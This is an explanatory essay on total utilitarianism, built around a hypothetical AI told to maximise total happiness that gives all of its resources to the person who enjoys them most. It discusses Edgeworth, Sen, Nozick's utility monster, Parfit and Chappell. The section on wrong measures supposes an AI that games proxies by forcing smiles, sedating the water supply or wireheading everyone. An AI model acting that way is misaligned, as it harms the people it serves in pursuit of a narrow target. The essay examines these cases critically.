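# Maximising total happiness by machine: why the sum can give everything to the person who enjoys a pleasure most

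## What it means to tell an AI to maximise total happiness

An AI has 100 hours of tickling to share among ten people, and its only instruction is to make total happiness as large as possible. Nine of them get 1 unit of happiness from each hour, and the tenth, Ana, gets 3. The AI gives Ana all 100 hours and the other nine nothing.

The instruction is a short form of classical utilitarianism, the moral view that one ought always to promote the sum of happiness minus suffering. Philosophers have argued over this view for more than two centuries, and the tickling case is one of many objections to it. In that case the sum goes up, but the result seems unfair to nine people and perhaps a little mad. To judge the objection, we need to separate the instruction into a theory of what is good for a person (happiness), a rule for combining different people's happiness (add it up) and a command about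 the resulting total (make it as large as possible). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists hedonism, aggregation and maximising as separate features of classical utilitarianism, and a critic can reject one of them and keep the rest.

### What is good for a person

Philosophers use the word "well-being" for whatever is good for someone in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) excludes wealth because it is valuable only as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about what does qualify, and most sort the candidate theories into three families that Derek Parfit set out in 1984, in wording quoted in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for someone is whatever would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, also called preference theories, it is whatever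 would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things listed usually include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure.

A hedonist asks only how the tickling feels to Ana. A desire theorist asks whether she wants it, since people can laugh helplessly while wanting the tickling to stop. An objective list theorist would count the pleasure as good for her, but would also consider what she misses during those 100 hours, including any say in how she spends them.

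The AI in the example works with hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, so "happiness" in its instruction means pleasure minus pain. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, people mostly use the word for a passing feeling of contentment, while psychologists who study happiness usually mean contentment or satisfaction with life, which they measure with self-reports and questionnaires. A hedonist AI would give a low score to a hard life with little pleasure, even if the person living it were satisfied with it.

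Jeremy Bentham gave hedonism its plainest modern form in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called pain and pleasure mankind's "two sovereign masters", and held that a thing serves a person's interest when it adds to the total of his pleasures or reduces the total of his pains. As an experience, a pleasure counts for more the stronger it is and the longer it lasts. Critics object that this gives reading Shakespeare no inherent advantage over being an oyster. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Well-Being* describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is the better choice if it lasts long enough. Many people say they would refuse it however long it lasted, though some accept the conclusion.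 John Stuart Mill tried to avoid the conclusion by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, but this may mean he was no longer a hedonist. The objection that tickling is a poor sort of pleasure, when raised against the tickling case, is also about the quality of pleasures and does not address the other nine people.

### From ten people to one number

A theory of well-being supplies ten numbers, one for each person. To choose between two ways of sharing out the hours, the AI needs a single score for each way, and it gets one from a welfare function: a rule that turns everyone's levels of well-being into one score for the outcome. For three people at levels 2, 5 and 8, the plain sum gives a score of 15, while a rule that looks only at the worst-off person gives 2. (Usage varies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, "welfare function" means one individual's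 numbers, and the combining rule has the name "social welfare functional".)

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Bentham reached the sum by claiming that a community is a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". In his procedure, we add up the pleasures and the pains that an action gives each person it affects, and find the balance between them. We then set the total of the good balances against the total of the bad ones.

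A century later Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, stated the goal more exactly as "the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain", with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. He acknowledged that this assumes every pleasure and pain has a size and that all the sizes fit on one scale. Otherwise, trying to maximise their sum would be "a mathematical absurdity".

Putting different people on that scale requires interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain in well-being is larger or smaller than another's. If Ben is one of the nine, an example is "An hour of tickling does more for Ana than for Ben." The sum also requires a ratio, such as three times as much, but it doesn't require a judgement about who is happier overall. If the AI's estimate of Ben's general contentment is 50 units too low, correcting it adds 50 to the total of every possible allocation,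 so their ranking doesn't change.

The remaining term is the conversion rate, which is how much happiness a person gets from one more unit of a resource. Ana gets 3 units of happiness from an hour of tickling, while Ben gets 1. Bentham already had this idea, and called a person's disposition to feel more or less pleasure from a given cause the "quantum of his sensibility". He listed 32 circumstances that affect it, including health, education, climate and money. He added that people also differ in which pleasures move them most, so one man may respond most to taste and another to sound. A conversion rate therefore depends on both the person and the resource, and Ana may have a high rate for tickling but a rate of zero for music.

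Sidgwick noticed that the same amount of happiness can be spread over the same people in many ways, and that the utilitarian formula alone does not choose between them. He added a principle of equality, for which he cited Bentham's maxim "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one". This principle does not guarantee equal shares, because Sidgwick used it only to break ties, when two courses of action produce equal sums or sums too close to tell apart. Ana's higher conversion rate means there is no tie to break. The sum itself treats people equally only in a thinner sense, which Chappell and co-authors call impartiality in *Types of Utilitarianism*, meaning that a given quantity of well-being has the same value no matter whose it is. Since an hour produces three times as much happiness for Ana as for Ben, her hour counts three times as much.

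The popular slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", combines two aims that can conflict. An equal division would please ten people, but the total is largest when one person gets everything. Sidgwick dropped "of the greatest number" from his own statement of the principle, remarking in the preface to *The Methods of Ethics* that the phrase's author had ultimately advised this. Bentham seems to have expected the number of people affected to matter most. In a note of 1822 he called the number of interests affected the circumstance that contributes most to the standard of right and wrong, and he was pleased to think his principle dangerous to any government that aimed at "the greatest happiness of a certain one". His expectation is reasonable if people's conversion rates are similar. In the tickling case they differ widely, so the principle he aimed at monarchs and their friends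 also favours a single person.

### What the command to maximise adds

A welfare function only ranks outcomes. Maximising means choosing the highest-ranked option and treating every lower one as falling short. Chappell and co-authors give the standard statement that, of everything an agent could do, only the act that yields the most well-being is right, and anything else is wrong. They also describe milder versions. Satisficing utilitarianism calls an action right if it produces enough well-being, so an AI with a low enough threshold could share the hours equally and stop there. But this ignores differences that matter above the threshold. If saving 999 people and saving 1,000 both produce enough well-being, someone who could do either would still act rightly by saving only 999. Scalar utilitarianism has no sharp line between right and wrong, and says that an action is better the more well-being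 it promotes. That softens the blame for falling short, but giving everything to Ana still ranks highest.

A human entertainer told to make the same ten people happy would probably give Ana a longer turn and then move on. She might notice Ben's face, feel that she had promised everyone a go, or find it strange to spend 100 hours on one guest. Her instruction would be incomplete, and she would fill it in from everything else she cares about. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe this as normal for people, who have many goals and weigh them against each other, often without noticing. They warn that an AI may pursue one goal at the expense of the rest, and that the danger grows with its power to optimise. The AI in the tickling case has only one goal, so being odd or leaving nine people out lowers an option's score only if it makes somebody less happy.

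The classical utilitarians offered the greatest total happiness as the standard that makes an action right, but they did not ask people to pursue it in every decision. Sidgwick insisted that people need not consciously aim at it, and should act from other motives if that makes the world happier. Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgement. Chappell and co-authors know of nobody who has defended utilitarianism as both a standard and a method for everyday decisions. They object to the method on practical grounds, because constant calculation is prone to error and can paralyse the person doing it.

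Nobody recommended an agent like this AI, which compares all the pleasures and pains that each alternative is likely to bring and adopts the one that promises the greatest happiness. Sidgwick called this the most obvious method. Crude versions of the scoring step already exist. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness* describes a model, trained on people's ratings of short written scenarios, that gave −4.6 to diverting a train so that it hits one person instead of three, and −7.9 to leaving the lever alone. The case for rules of thumb rests largely on people being bad at this sort of arithmetic, so it is much weaker for a machine that is fast and accurate, though it keeps some force if the machine is fast but inaccurate. An AI that had guessed Ana's conversion rate from the volume of her laughter would have good reason to hesitate before committing 100 hours on the basis of that guess. The tickling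 case removes that reason by stipulating that the numbers are correct.

### A wrong measure and a wrong sum

That stipulation separates two failures that are easy to confuse because both end with a machine doing something awful in the name of happiness.

An AI has a wrong measure when the quantity it adds up is not happiness. If it counts smiles, it will look for easy ways to produce them, and a miserable person's smile will count as much as any other. If it counts calm answers on a questionnaire, it can raise the total by putting a sedative in the water supply. The remedy, at least in principle, is to give the AI a measure that tracks how people actually feel, which removes its reason to force smiles.

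An AI has a "wrong sum" problem when it measures and adds up everyone's happiness correctly, but the outcome with the highest total is still objectionable. The tickling case is an example. Measuring more accurately wouldn't change the fact that Ana gets 3 units of happiness an hour and Ben gets 1.

The difference affects who has to fix the problem. Korinek and Balwit identify three steps at which delegating a task to an AI can go wrong: the person in charge has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and have the system turn it into the right actions. Counting smiles usually fails at the second step, since she wanted happiness and the machine received a proxy for it. In Ana's case, the second and third steps go perfectly. If there is a mistake, the person in charge made it by asking for the largest sum when she wanted something else, and better sensors or training can't correct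 that.

Drugs and electrodes are harder to classify. The AI Safety Book uses "wireheading" to mean bypassing the ordinary routes to happiness and stimulating pleasure directly, and says a powerful AI told to increase happiness might do this to everyone. If a drug only makes people look content, the AI is using the wrong measure on any theory of well-being. If it produces intense and lasting pleasure, a consistent hedonist has to call it a success, while an objective list theorist will say that the AI measured the wrong thing because it left out friendship and achievement. So whether a measure is wrong depends partly on which theory is right. Unlike the tickling case, wireheading doesn't require the AI to favour one person, since it could give everyone an electrode.

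A richer theory of well-being would probably get rid of the tickling, which does little for anyone's knowledge or friendships, but it would not necessarily rescue the other nine. Suppose the AI adds up knowledge and achievement instead, and has 100 hours of tutoring to give. If one pupil turns each hour into three times as much well-being as any of the others, however many hours she has already had, the AI maximises the total by giving her all 100. Desire theories can also lead to unequal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts a modest person who is content with cheap food and someone whom only caviar will satisfy. An AI that maximised satisfied desires on a fixed budget would feed many people of the first kind before it bought any caviar for the second.

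## The tickling case, step by step

The conclusion that Ana should get every hour rests on four premises:

1. The AI ought to do whatever makes total happiness largest.
2. Happiness is comparable across people, so Ana's units and Ben's units can go into the same sum.
3. Ana has the highest conversion rate. She gets 3 units of happiness from an hour of tickling, and everyone else gets 1.
4. Ana's returns do not diminish enough to matter. However many hours she has already had, one more adds more happiness for her than it would for anyone else.

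Therefore the AI ought to give Ana all 100 hours.

An equal split gives each person ten hours, which produces 30 units for Ana and 10 for each of the other nine people, or 120 in total. If the AI moves an hour from Ben to Ana, he loses 1 unit and she gains 3, so the total rises to 122. Moving all 90 of the other people's hours to Ana adds 180 units and brings the total to 300, after which no swap can raise it further. Inequality alone doesn't raise the total, since giving all 100 hours to Ben would produce only 100 units, less than the equal split.

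The arithmetic also assumes that the number of hours is fixed and that each person's happiness depends only on his or her own share. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this kind of case the "pure distribution problem" and compares it to cutting up a cake. Loosening these assumptions changes the result less than one might expect. If the other nine resented being left out, each of them would have to lose 20 units, twice what an equal share would have given them, before the equal split scored as well as giving Ana everything. If part of each hour were lost in moving it from Ben to Ana, the AI would still move it as long as more than 20 minutes arrived.

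Most moral objections to the tickling case are objections to maximising the sum. Prioritarians, who think a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, would replace the sum with a different welfare function. Defenders of individual rights say that no score can determine what the AI may do to the other nine, however the AI calculates it. The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum by trying to prove that rational and impartial people must add up well-being.

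Sceptics about interpersonal comparison question a different premise. They doubt there is any fact about whether an hour of tickling feels three times as good to Ana as to Ben. Others may object that nobody has a conversion rate as high as Ana's. People make the same objection to Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imagined being that gains more from any sacrifice by others than they lose. The argument also assumes a fixed population, because an AI that could create people might do better by making more Anas. We can use a little algebra to test how much the premise about diminishing returns matters, which we can't do for the other premises.

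### How far diminishing returns help

Utilitarians usually answer worries about equality by pointing out that an extra amount of most goods benefits you less the more you already have. *The Equality Objection*, which defends utilitarianism against the charge that it neglects equality, first replies that utilitarians care about equality for its benefits, largely because of these diminishing returns. An extra hundred pounds usually does more for a poor family than for a rich one, so spreading money more evenly tends to raise total happiness.

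Tickling surely has diminishing returns as well. Ana might love the first hour and be sick of it by the fortieth. But she can still get every hour if her enjoyment declines slowly enough. Suppose her first hour gives her 3 units, each later hour gives slightly less, and her hundredth gives a little over 1. Nobody else gets more than 1 unit from an hour, so the AI still gives her all 100. It would stop only when her next hour would give her less than somebody else would get from a first hour.

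When they do fall that far, the total is largest only if the last minute of tickling adds the same amount of happiness for everyone who gets any. If it adds more for Ana than for Ben, moving a minute from him to her raises the total. If it adds less, moving a minute from her to him raises the total. Economists call the happiness from a small extra amount "marginal utility", and say that marginal utilities must be equal.

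Now suppose that a person's happiness is the conversion rate times the square root of the hours, so four times as many hours give only twice as much happiness. Call Ana's hours a and each other person's hours b. Ana's happiness is 3√a, so extra time adds happiness at a rate of 3/(2√a) per hour. For each of the others, the rate is 1/(2√b). Total happiness is highest when these rates are equal, so √a = 3√b. Squaring both sides gives a = 9b, which means Ana gets nine times as many hours as anyone else. Since a + 9b = 100, she gets 50 hours and the other nine get about 5.6 each.

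This is a real improvement for the nine. Giving Ana all 100 hours would now produce only 30 units in total, less than the 38 from an equal split, while the best division produces about 42. But the best division still favours Ana. It makes her nine times as happy as Ben, with about 21 units to his 2.4, compared with three times as happy in the equal split. Ben already has a low conversion rate, and the AI adds to that disadvantage by giving him fewer hours.

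Returns can diminish faster than this. If happiness is the conversion rate times the logarithm of the hours, an extra hour adds happiness at a rate of 3/a for Ana and 1/b for Ben. Setting these equal gives a = 3b, so Ana gets 25 hours and the others get about 8.3 each. With a logarithm, having no hours counts as infinitely bad, so the AI will never leave anyone with nothing. That seems wrong for tickling, though it's more reasonable for food.

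The table adds two other curves. In one, returns diminish very slowly, so doubling the hours multiplies happiness by about 1.87. In the other, happiness levels off towards a ceiling, and a person reaches 91% of it after ten hours.

| Happiness equals the conversion rate times | Ana's share | Share of each other person |
|---|---|---|
| hours | 100 hours | nothing |
| hours to the power 0.9 | almost 100 hours | about 6 seconds |
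| the square root of hours | 50 hours | about 5.6 hours |
| the logarithm of hours | 25 hours | about 8.3 hours |
| hours ÷ (1 + hours) | about 16.8 hours | about 9.2 hours |

Ana gets more than ten hours in every row, however sharply the returns fall. At an equal split, everyone has the same amount of time, and Ana's curve has the same shape as the others but is three times as high. Her next minute therefore adds three times as much as Ben's, so the AI can raise the total by giving her some of his time.

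Ana might not get the largest share in two cases. If nobody gets any pleasure from tickling after the tenth hour, ten hours each is the best division. If Ana tires of it much faster than the others, so that her pleasure curve has a different shape from theirs, she could even end up with less than they do. Neither would limit her share much if the AI were handing out money instead, because she can spend it on something new when she gets bored.

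Ana's share also depends on the size of the group. In a town of 1,000 people with square-root returns, the AI would give Ana about 54 minutes of the 100 hours and everyone else about 6 minutes each. That looks more like a modest privilege than a monopoly, and it is probably the best case for the utilitarian reply. Without diminishing returns, the AI would give her all 100 hours.

A higher conversion rate has the opposite effect. In the group of ten, with square-root returns, Ana's share rises from 50% to 92% if she gets 10 units where the others get 1, and to 99.9% if she gets 100. So diminishing returns soften the result but do not remove it. An online essay, *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, traces the problem to utilitarians putting no value on equality for its own sake. They favour sharing because it usually raises the total, and have no reason to share when it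 does not.

Returns can also increase. A beginner may get little happiness from the first few hours of piano lessons and a great deal from the hundredth. Suppose ten people share 100 hours, and each person's happiness is the square of the hours they get. Ten hours each give 100 units per person, or 1,000 in total, while 100 hours for one person give 10,000. The AI would then give all the hours to one person, whom it could choose at random, even though all ten are equally good at turning hours into happiness.

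### Edgeworth and the capacity for pleasure

The Victorian economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth reached the same conclusion and approved of it. Near the start of *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he asked how to divide a fixed quantity of fuel among engines of different efficiency to get as much energy as possible. Should the more efficient engines get more fuel, and if so, always or only sometimes? He thought this illustrated "fairly well the problem of utilitarian distribution".

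An engine can produce more energy overall and still get little out of an extra gallon. Edgeworth dealt with this when he defined a person's capacity for happiness in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), an article he reprinted in the book. One person has more capacity than another if he gets more pleasure from the same amount of "means" (chiefly wealth) and also from the same addition to it. Ana satisfies both conditions if she is three times as happy as Ben at every number of hours.

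He handed out the means in small portions, assuming that everyone already had enough to reach the zero point, where life is neither happy nor unhappy. Each portion goes to someone with the highest capacity, until that group has so much that another portion would do more good in the group below.

We can apply this procedure to the tickling case with square-root returns, one hour at a time. Ana gets the first two hours, which add 3 units and then 1.24. A third hour would add only 0.95 for her, while a first hour adds 1 for anybody else, so the other nine get an hour each. Ana then gets the next eleven hours before anyone else gets a second hour.

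Edgeworth concluded that people of equal capacity should have equal means, and that in general "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". The words "and more pleasure" are not in the 1879 article. They make the conclusion harsher, but they are correct, because in his model the people who already enjoy things more end up further ahead.

Edgeworth had been working on this since his first book, in 1877. Baccini (2025) reconstructs that book's formula in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*. In the formula, a creature's pleasure is its capacity multiplied by a function with diminishing returns. The square-root version of Ana fits this form, with a capacity of 3. Edgeworth meant the formula to cover animals too, and he denied that sound utilitarianism had ever counted Mr Pongo, a famous gorilla of the time, as equal to a person.

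But he also noticed that comparing capacity for happiness per head can be misleading. A hundred philosophers would enjoy more happiness than a hundred capuchin monkeys, he wrote, but the food that keeps the monkeys healthy might not feed twenty philosophers. If it fed exactly twenty, feeding the philosophers would produce more total happiness only if each were more than five times as happy as a monkey.

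Edgeworth's argument was much weaker when he applied it to human beings. In 1877 he was fairly cautious and saw no case for unequal shares between classes as close together as those of what he called the "modern Aryan races". Two years later he found a utilitarian basis for the privileges "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex", because he supposed that their holders had more capacity for pleasure. He wanted to concentrate education on those who were already most advanced, and in 1881 he suggested giving extra votes to people with a greater capacity for happiness.

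Edgeworth conceded that some of these applications relied on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences, and hoped that a future science of measuring pleasure would supply better figures. William Thompson, an earlier writer on the distribution of wealth, had objected that such differences were artificial products of education. If he was right, the rich might enjoy music more only because they could afford lessons. Edgeworth replied that hardly anyone would still say this, given modern knowledge of heredity.

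Baccini argues that Edgeworth used the apparent neutrality of science to justify the existing social order. That seems right to me about how he applied the algebra, though the algebra itself is sound. If people are ranked by their capacity for pleasure, the resulting allocation favours those at the top, whether or not any evidence supports the ranking.

Edgeworth accepted that the happiness of "some of the lower classes" might be sacrificed to that of the higher ones, but he thought the sacrifice would stop short of starvation, because the pleasures of the best-off could not outweigh such severe privation. He argued that in a famine even people with unequal capacities for pleasure should get equal shares, provided that having nothing is infinitely painful.

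The logarithmic version of the tickling case supports this in one sense. Ana always gets three times as much as Ben, so the gap between them is nearly 17 hours when there are 100 hours to share, but only 10 minutes when there is one hour. Edgeworth also allowed a minimum above the zero point of happiness for political reasons, partly because misery among the lower classes causes unrest. Baccini points out that this limit comes from outside the theory and is not based on anyone's rights.

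### Sen's pleasure-wizard

Nearly a century later, Sen turned the same result into an objection. If everyone gets the same happiness from the same income, the utilitarian division of a fixed sum is equal. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the utilitarian was only trying to equalise what the last pound adds to each person's happiness, and equal happiness came about by accident. When people differ in how much happiness they get from the same income, equalising what the last pound adds no longer makes them equally happy.

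Sen's example has two people. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any level of income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Maximising the sum of their utilities means giving the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person ends up with less money as well as getting less utility from any given amount.

Sen did not choose a particular curve, but square-root returns illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the disabled person has income d and happiness ½√d, while the pleasure-wizard has income w and happiness √w. The last pound adds the same happiness for each person when 1/(4√d) = 1/(2√w), which gives w = 4d. The disabled person therefore receives 20% of the income and the pleasure-wizard 80%. To make them equally happy, we would have to swap the shares, giving the disabled person 80%. That would reduce total happiness by a fifth.

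Both divisions have some claim to treat the two people equally, because an extra pound would do as much for one as for the other under the first, and they end up equally happy under the second. Utilitarians such as Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Hare argue that giving equal weight to equal interests leads to maximising total happiness. Sen replies that once people differ, it is far from clear why equal weight should concern only the gain from the next pound and ignore how well each person is doing overall.

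Sen acknowledged that a disabled person may be less happy than others at every level of income and still gain more from an extra pound, perhaps because it would go towards a wheelchair. Maximising total happiness would then favour that person. Sen's objection applies only to people who are worse off overall and also gain less from extra income at the point of equal division. How many real people are in that position is an empirical question. But low conversion rates are more plausible than Ana's enormous one. In the discussion under *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, one contributor observes that people with severe illnesses may need thousands of dollars for things that others have almost for free, such as being able to walk.

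One could try to avoid this result by redefining the units so that each unit of the disabled person's happiness counts for more. Maximising the new sum might then give him the larger income. Sen replies that the new numbers would no longer measure how much happiness anyone gets. They would reflect a prior judgement about whose happiness matters most, which the sum was supposed to settle.

Sen had already turned his objection into a formal principle, the Weak Equity Axiom, which Matsuyama's *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* traces to Sen's book *On Economic Inequality* (1973). In that version, if one person is worse off than another whenever their incomes are equal, the best division of income must give that person more. Sen's *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974) relaxed this to require only that the worse-off person get no less.

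Even the relaxed version conflicts with maximising the sum. Suppose one person's welfare at every income is a fraction m of the other's, where m is between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the last pound adds the same amount to each person's welfare. At equal incomes it adds only m times as much for the worse-off person, so the other person must have a higher income to bring his gain from the last pound down to the same level. This holds for any welfare curve with diminishing returns. In the tickling case, if the ten people's happiness depends only on the tickling, the relaxed axiom limits Ana to ten hours, because none of the other nine may get less than she does.

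The axiom also has an awkward consequence. Suppose returns again follow a square root, but the disabled person gets only a hundredth as much happiness as the pleasure-wizard from any income. Moving from the utilitarian division to an equal split raises the disabled person's happiness by 0.07 units and lowers the pleasure-wizard's by 2.9. Many people who dislike the utilitarian division would hesitate to make that change, yet the 1973 version of the axiom requires giving the disabled person more than half the money. By 1979 Sen had conceded that the axiom was "unnecessarily demanding" as a way of rejecting utilitarianism, and credited the philosopher James Griffin with a telling critique of it.

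His fallback position is weaker and much harder to dismiss. It holds that the worse-off person's claim must carry some weight alongside the claim of whoever would gain most, even if it doesn't always win. A utilitarian gives it none. Suppose Ben is in constant pain from an illness that tickling doesn't relieve, so his happiness is −50 before the AI allocates any hours. With constant returns, an hour would still give him 1 unit and Ana 3, so the AI would still give all 100 hours to her.

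## The utility monster and the replies to it

Ana's good luck deprives the other nine only of what they might have had, but in 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a being whose good luck would deprive other people of everything they already have.

Nozick describes "utility monsters" in two sentences on page 41 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in a passage included in the excerpt *Constraints and Animals*. These monsters gain enormously more from "any sacrifice of others" than the victims lose. Maximising total utility would therefore seem to require feeding us all into "the monster's maw", which Nozick considered plainly unacceptable.

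In the tickling case, the nine go without something they never had, whereas a utility monster's neighbours lose their food, their homes and eventually their lives. This difference does not affect the sum, because the total ends up one unit lower than it could have been whether Ben loses a unit of happiness or is never given one.

The word "any" also matters, because Ana's rate of 3 applies only to hours of tickling. Suppose the rest of Ben's life holds 1,000 units of happiness. The AI could raise the total by killing him only if his death freed at least 334 hours of tickling for Ana. A monster would gain more than 1,000 units from his death, more again from his sister's, and so on. Nozick never mentions a ceiling on these gains, but he seems to rule one out, since a monster whose happiness levelled off would eventually gain less from a sacrifice than the victim lost.

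### Unequal giving and harming

In *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021), Chappell tries to separate several reasons people may recoil from the monster. Some think morality should not demand such large sacrifices from anyone, and others think that taking things from people violates their rights. Plenty of other examples would illustrate these two objections equally well. A third objection, that one individual's interests should not outweigh everyone else's combined, does require a monster. Chappell isolates it by imagining resources that nobody owns yet.

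In the tickling case nobody owns the hours, but we can change that. Suppose each of the ten people holds a ticket for ten hours, and the AI confiscates nine people's tickets and gives them to Ana. She still ends up with 300 units and the others with nothing, yet many people will find this worse. If they are right, the taking is part of what is wrong with the monster, but it can't explain what is wrong with the original case. Nozick's remedy, a set of limits on what anyone may do to a person whatever the total, would protect the tickets but would not settle how to share out hours that belong to nobody.

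Nozick's objection would apply even to a monster that gained only 1% more than its victims lost, because he thought a principle was "unacceptably strong" if it let us inflict suffering on one person to spare another slightly greater suffering.

### Whether anyone can imagine a monster

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that the monster's happiness would have to outweigh the suffering of several billion people living on starvation rations, whom a small fraction of its resources would relieve. If the total is still highest when the monster keeps everything, its life must be millions of times better than any life we have come across. Parfit suggests thinking of the luckiest person you know, then asking what a life would have to be like to be a million times as much worth living. The gap between that life and our best lives would resemble the gap between our best lives and the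 life of a barely conscious oyster. He concludes that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way" (p. 389), which casts doubt on the force of the example.

Parfit called the monster a "deep impossibility", meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. He still did not think we could simply ignore it, because even a deeply impossible case may partly test a moral principle.

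His argument does little to answer Ana's case. She enjoys tickling three times as much as her neighbours do, and most of us know someone who gets three times as much out of opera or football as we do. Even with all 100 hours, she gets only thirty times as much happiness as Ben would get from an equal share.

Ana can take everything without being godlike because she only has to gain more from each hour than the one person who gives it up, not more than the other nine combined.

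Her overall happiness doesn't matter either. If her life were so bad that the tickling lifted her only from −1,000 to −700, she would still get all of it. She gets the resources because her gain from the next hour is high, whereas Parfit's argument is about how well off the monster ends up.

Parfit does have a point about scale. Suppose the AI is dividing the whole world's resources into 8 billion equal shares, each worth 1 unit to an ordinary person and 3 to Ana. If her returns never diminish, she gets every share, for a total of 24 billion units, and her life is 24 billion times as good as an ordinary one. Constant returns are easy to imagine over 100 hours, but here they require the kind of life that Parfit says we can't imagine. With square-root returns, she would get only about nine of the 8 billion shares. His reply is therefore strong when one person would consume a planet's resources,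 but weak when the budget is small.

### People who live longer

If the gain from the next hour is what matters, real utility monsters might exist, and people with long lives are natural candidates. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and consuming an amount c in one period gives a person happiness u(c) in that period, with diminishing returns. Ordinary people live for one period and long-lived people for K periods. A long-lived person who spreads an amount x evenly over his life has a lifetime happiness of K × u(x/K).

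If an ordinary person and a long-lived person have the same amount of money, an extra pound adds more happiness for the long-lived person, because he has to spread his money over a longer life. Total happiness is highest when the last pound adds the same amount of happiness for everyone, which happens when each long-lived person gets K times as much money as each ordinary person.

With square-root returns, K × √(x/K) equals √K × √x. Someone who lives nine times as long as other people therefore affects the division as much as someone whose conversion rate is three times theirs. In a group of ten, either would get 50 of the 100 hours.

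Whether this makes anybody a monster depends on how little the others get. Suppose there are N ordinary people and L long-lived ones, and we count the long-lived as a collective monster if each ordinary person gets no more than a fraction S of an equal share. This happens when

K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) × N/L.

Suppose S is a tenth. If half the population were long-lived, that half would have to live at least 19 times as long as everyone else. One long-lived person among nine ordinary people would have to live 91 times as long as they do, and the figure rises with the number of ordinary people. Even Methuselah, who lived to 969 in the Bible, would fall well short.

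Real differences are much smaller. In Australia, the median age at death is about 84 for women and 78 for men, and people who die after the median live roughly 40% longer on average than those who die before it. If K is 1.4 and the two groups are equal in size, each shorter-lived person gets 83% of an equal share.

In this model, a person who gets K times as much also has K times as many years to live on it, so everyone has the same amount per year. Few people would call that predation, and a state pension does something similar. Someone who expects to die at 50 could still complain about getting less in total as well as a shorter life. Nozick could object even to a small transfer, because he rejects the idea that somebody else's larger gain justifies it.

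### A monster in agony

Chappell's own monster, the "Negative Utility Monster" or NUM, lives for an enormously long time, can't be killed and suffers immensely at every moment. Chappell supposes that any resource that could relieve a human's mild suffering for a week could instead relieve NUM's agony for a year. If nobody owns the resources yet, maximising the total means giving NUM all of them. Chappell thinks this is very plausibly the right thing to do, and many readers will agree. If it is right, there is nothing wrong in principle with letting one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

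Chappell offers two explanations of why Nozick's monster seems so much worse. One is that happiness may have an upper limit while suffering has none. When we try to imagine Nozick's monster, we may be picturing a creature with a modest limit, and sacrificing everybody to that creature would lower the total. In support of a limit, he considers a choice between a guaranteed fifty more good years and a coin toss between a hundred good years and instant death. Taking the coin toss seems irrational, even if people didn't become frail with age, so a hundred good years seem to be worth less than twice as much as fifty. He suggests this is because the projects that matter most to us fit within a normal lifespan.

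This is awkward for a hedonist, who has to explain why the second fifty years of pleasure count for less than the first. It also can't explain the reaction to Ana, since we can easily imagine someone who likes tickling that much.

Chappell's other explanation is prioritarian. NUM is the worst-off individual in existence, so prioritarians give extra weight to relieving him, while Nozick's monster may already be doing well. Chappell thinks this should reassure utilitarians, because they already have replies to prioritarianism and the monster raises no new problem. But the prioritarian objection can still be a good one even though it isn't new. If we think Ana's next unit matters less because she is already happy, we think the AI is using the wrong welfare function.

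Perhaps relief from pain matters more than extra pleasure, whoever gets it. The plain sum counts a unit of each equally. To separate this idea from priority for the worse off, suppose Ana is cheerful apart from a slight headache, which an hour of tickling would cure. Ben is at −50 with an illness that the tickling wouldn't relieve, though he would enjoy it. The hour is worth 1 unit to either of them. Someone who puts relief first gives the hour to Ana, and a prioritarian gives it to Ben. I expect most people would choose Ben, which suggests that how badly off someone is matters more here than whether the benefit is relief or pleasure.

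Chappell also considers a case with only ten resources. NUM is at −220 and nine other people are at −200, and each resource relieves 2 units of suffering for NUM or 1 unit for anyone else. Giving everything to NUM brings all ten people to −200. Giving each person one resource leaves NUM at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer the equal distribution, although it relieves only 11 units of suffering instead of 20 and mostly helps those who were already better off. Chappell disagrees, because he thinks it unfair to treat people identically when one has a greater need. But their preference may help explain the reaction to the tickling case, where part of the complaint is surely that everyone should get a turn.

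The intuition in NUM's favour is weaker when helping him means taking resources from people who already have them, even if this kills them. Chappell admits that sacrificing everybody is then much less obviously correct, though he still thinks it defensible. He suggests that utilitarians could accuse their critics of status quo bias, since we just happen to hold the resources NUM needs.

### Accepting the conclusion

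A utilitarian can also say that Ana should get everything and that our discomfort is a mistake. *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* discusses two relevant strategies, which are to show that an intuition comes from an unreliable process and to accept the counterintuitive result. In *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor says that utilitarians have to accept a related result, in which beings with higher utility replace everyone else. The contributor also says that testing moral theories against intuitions about lots of particular cases is the wrong way to assess them.

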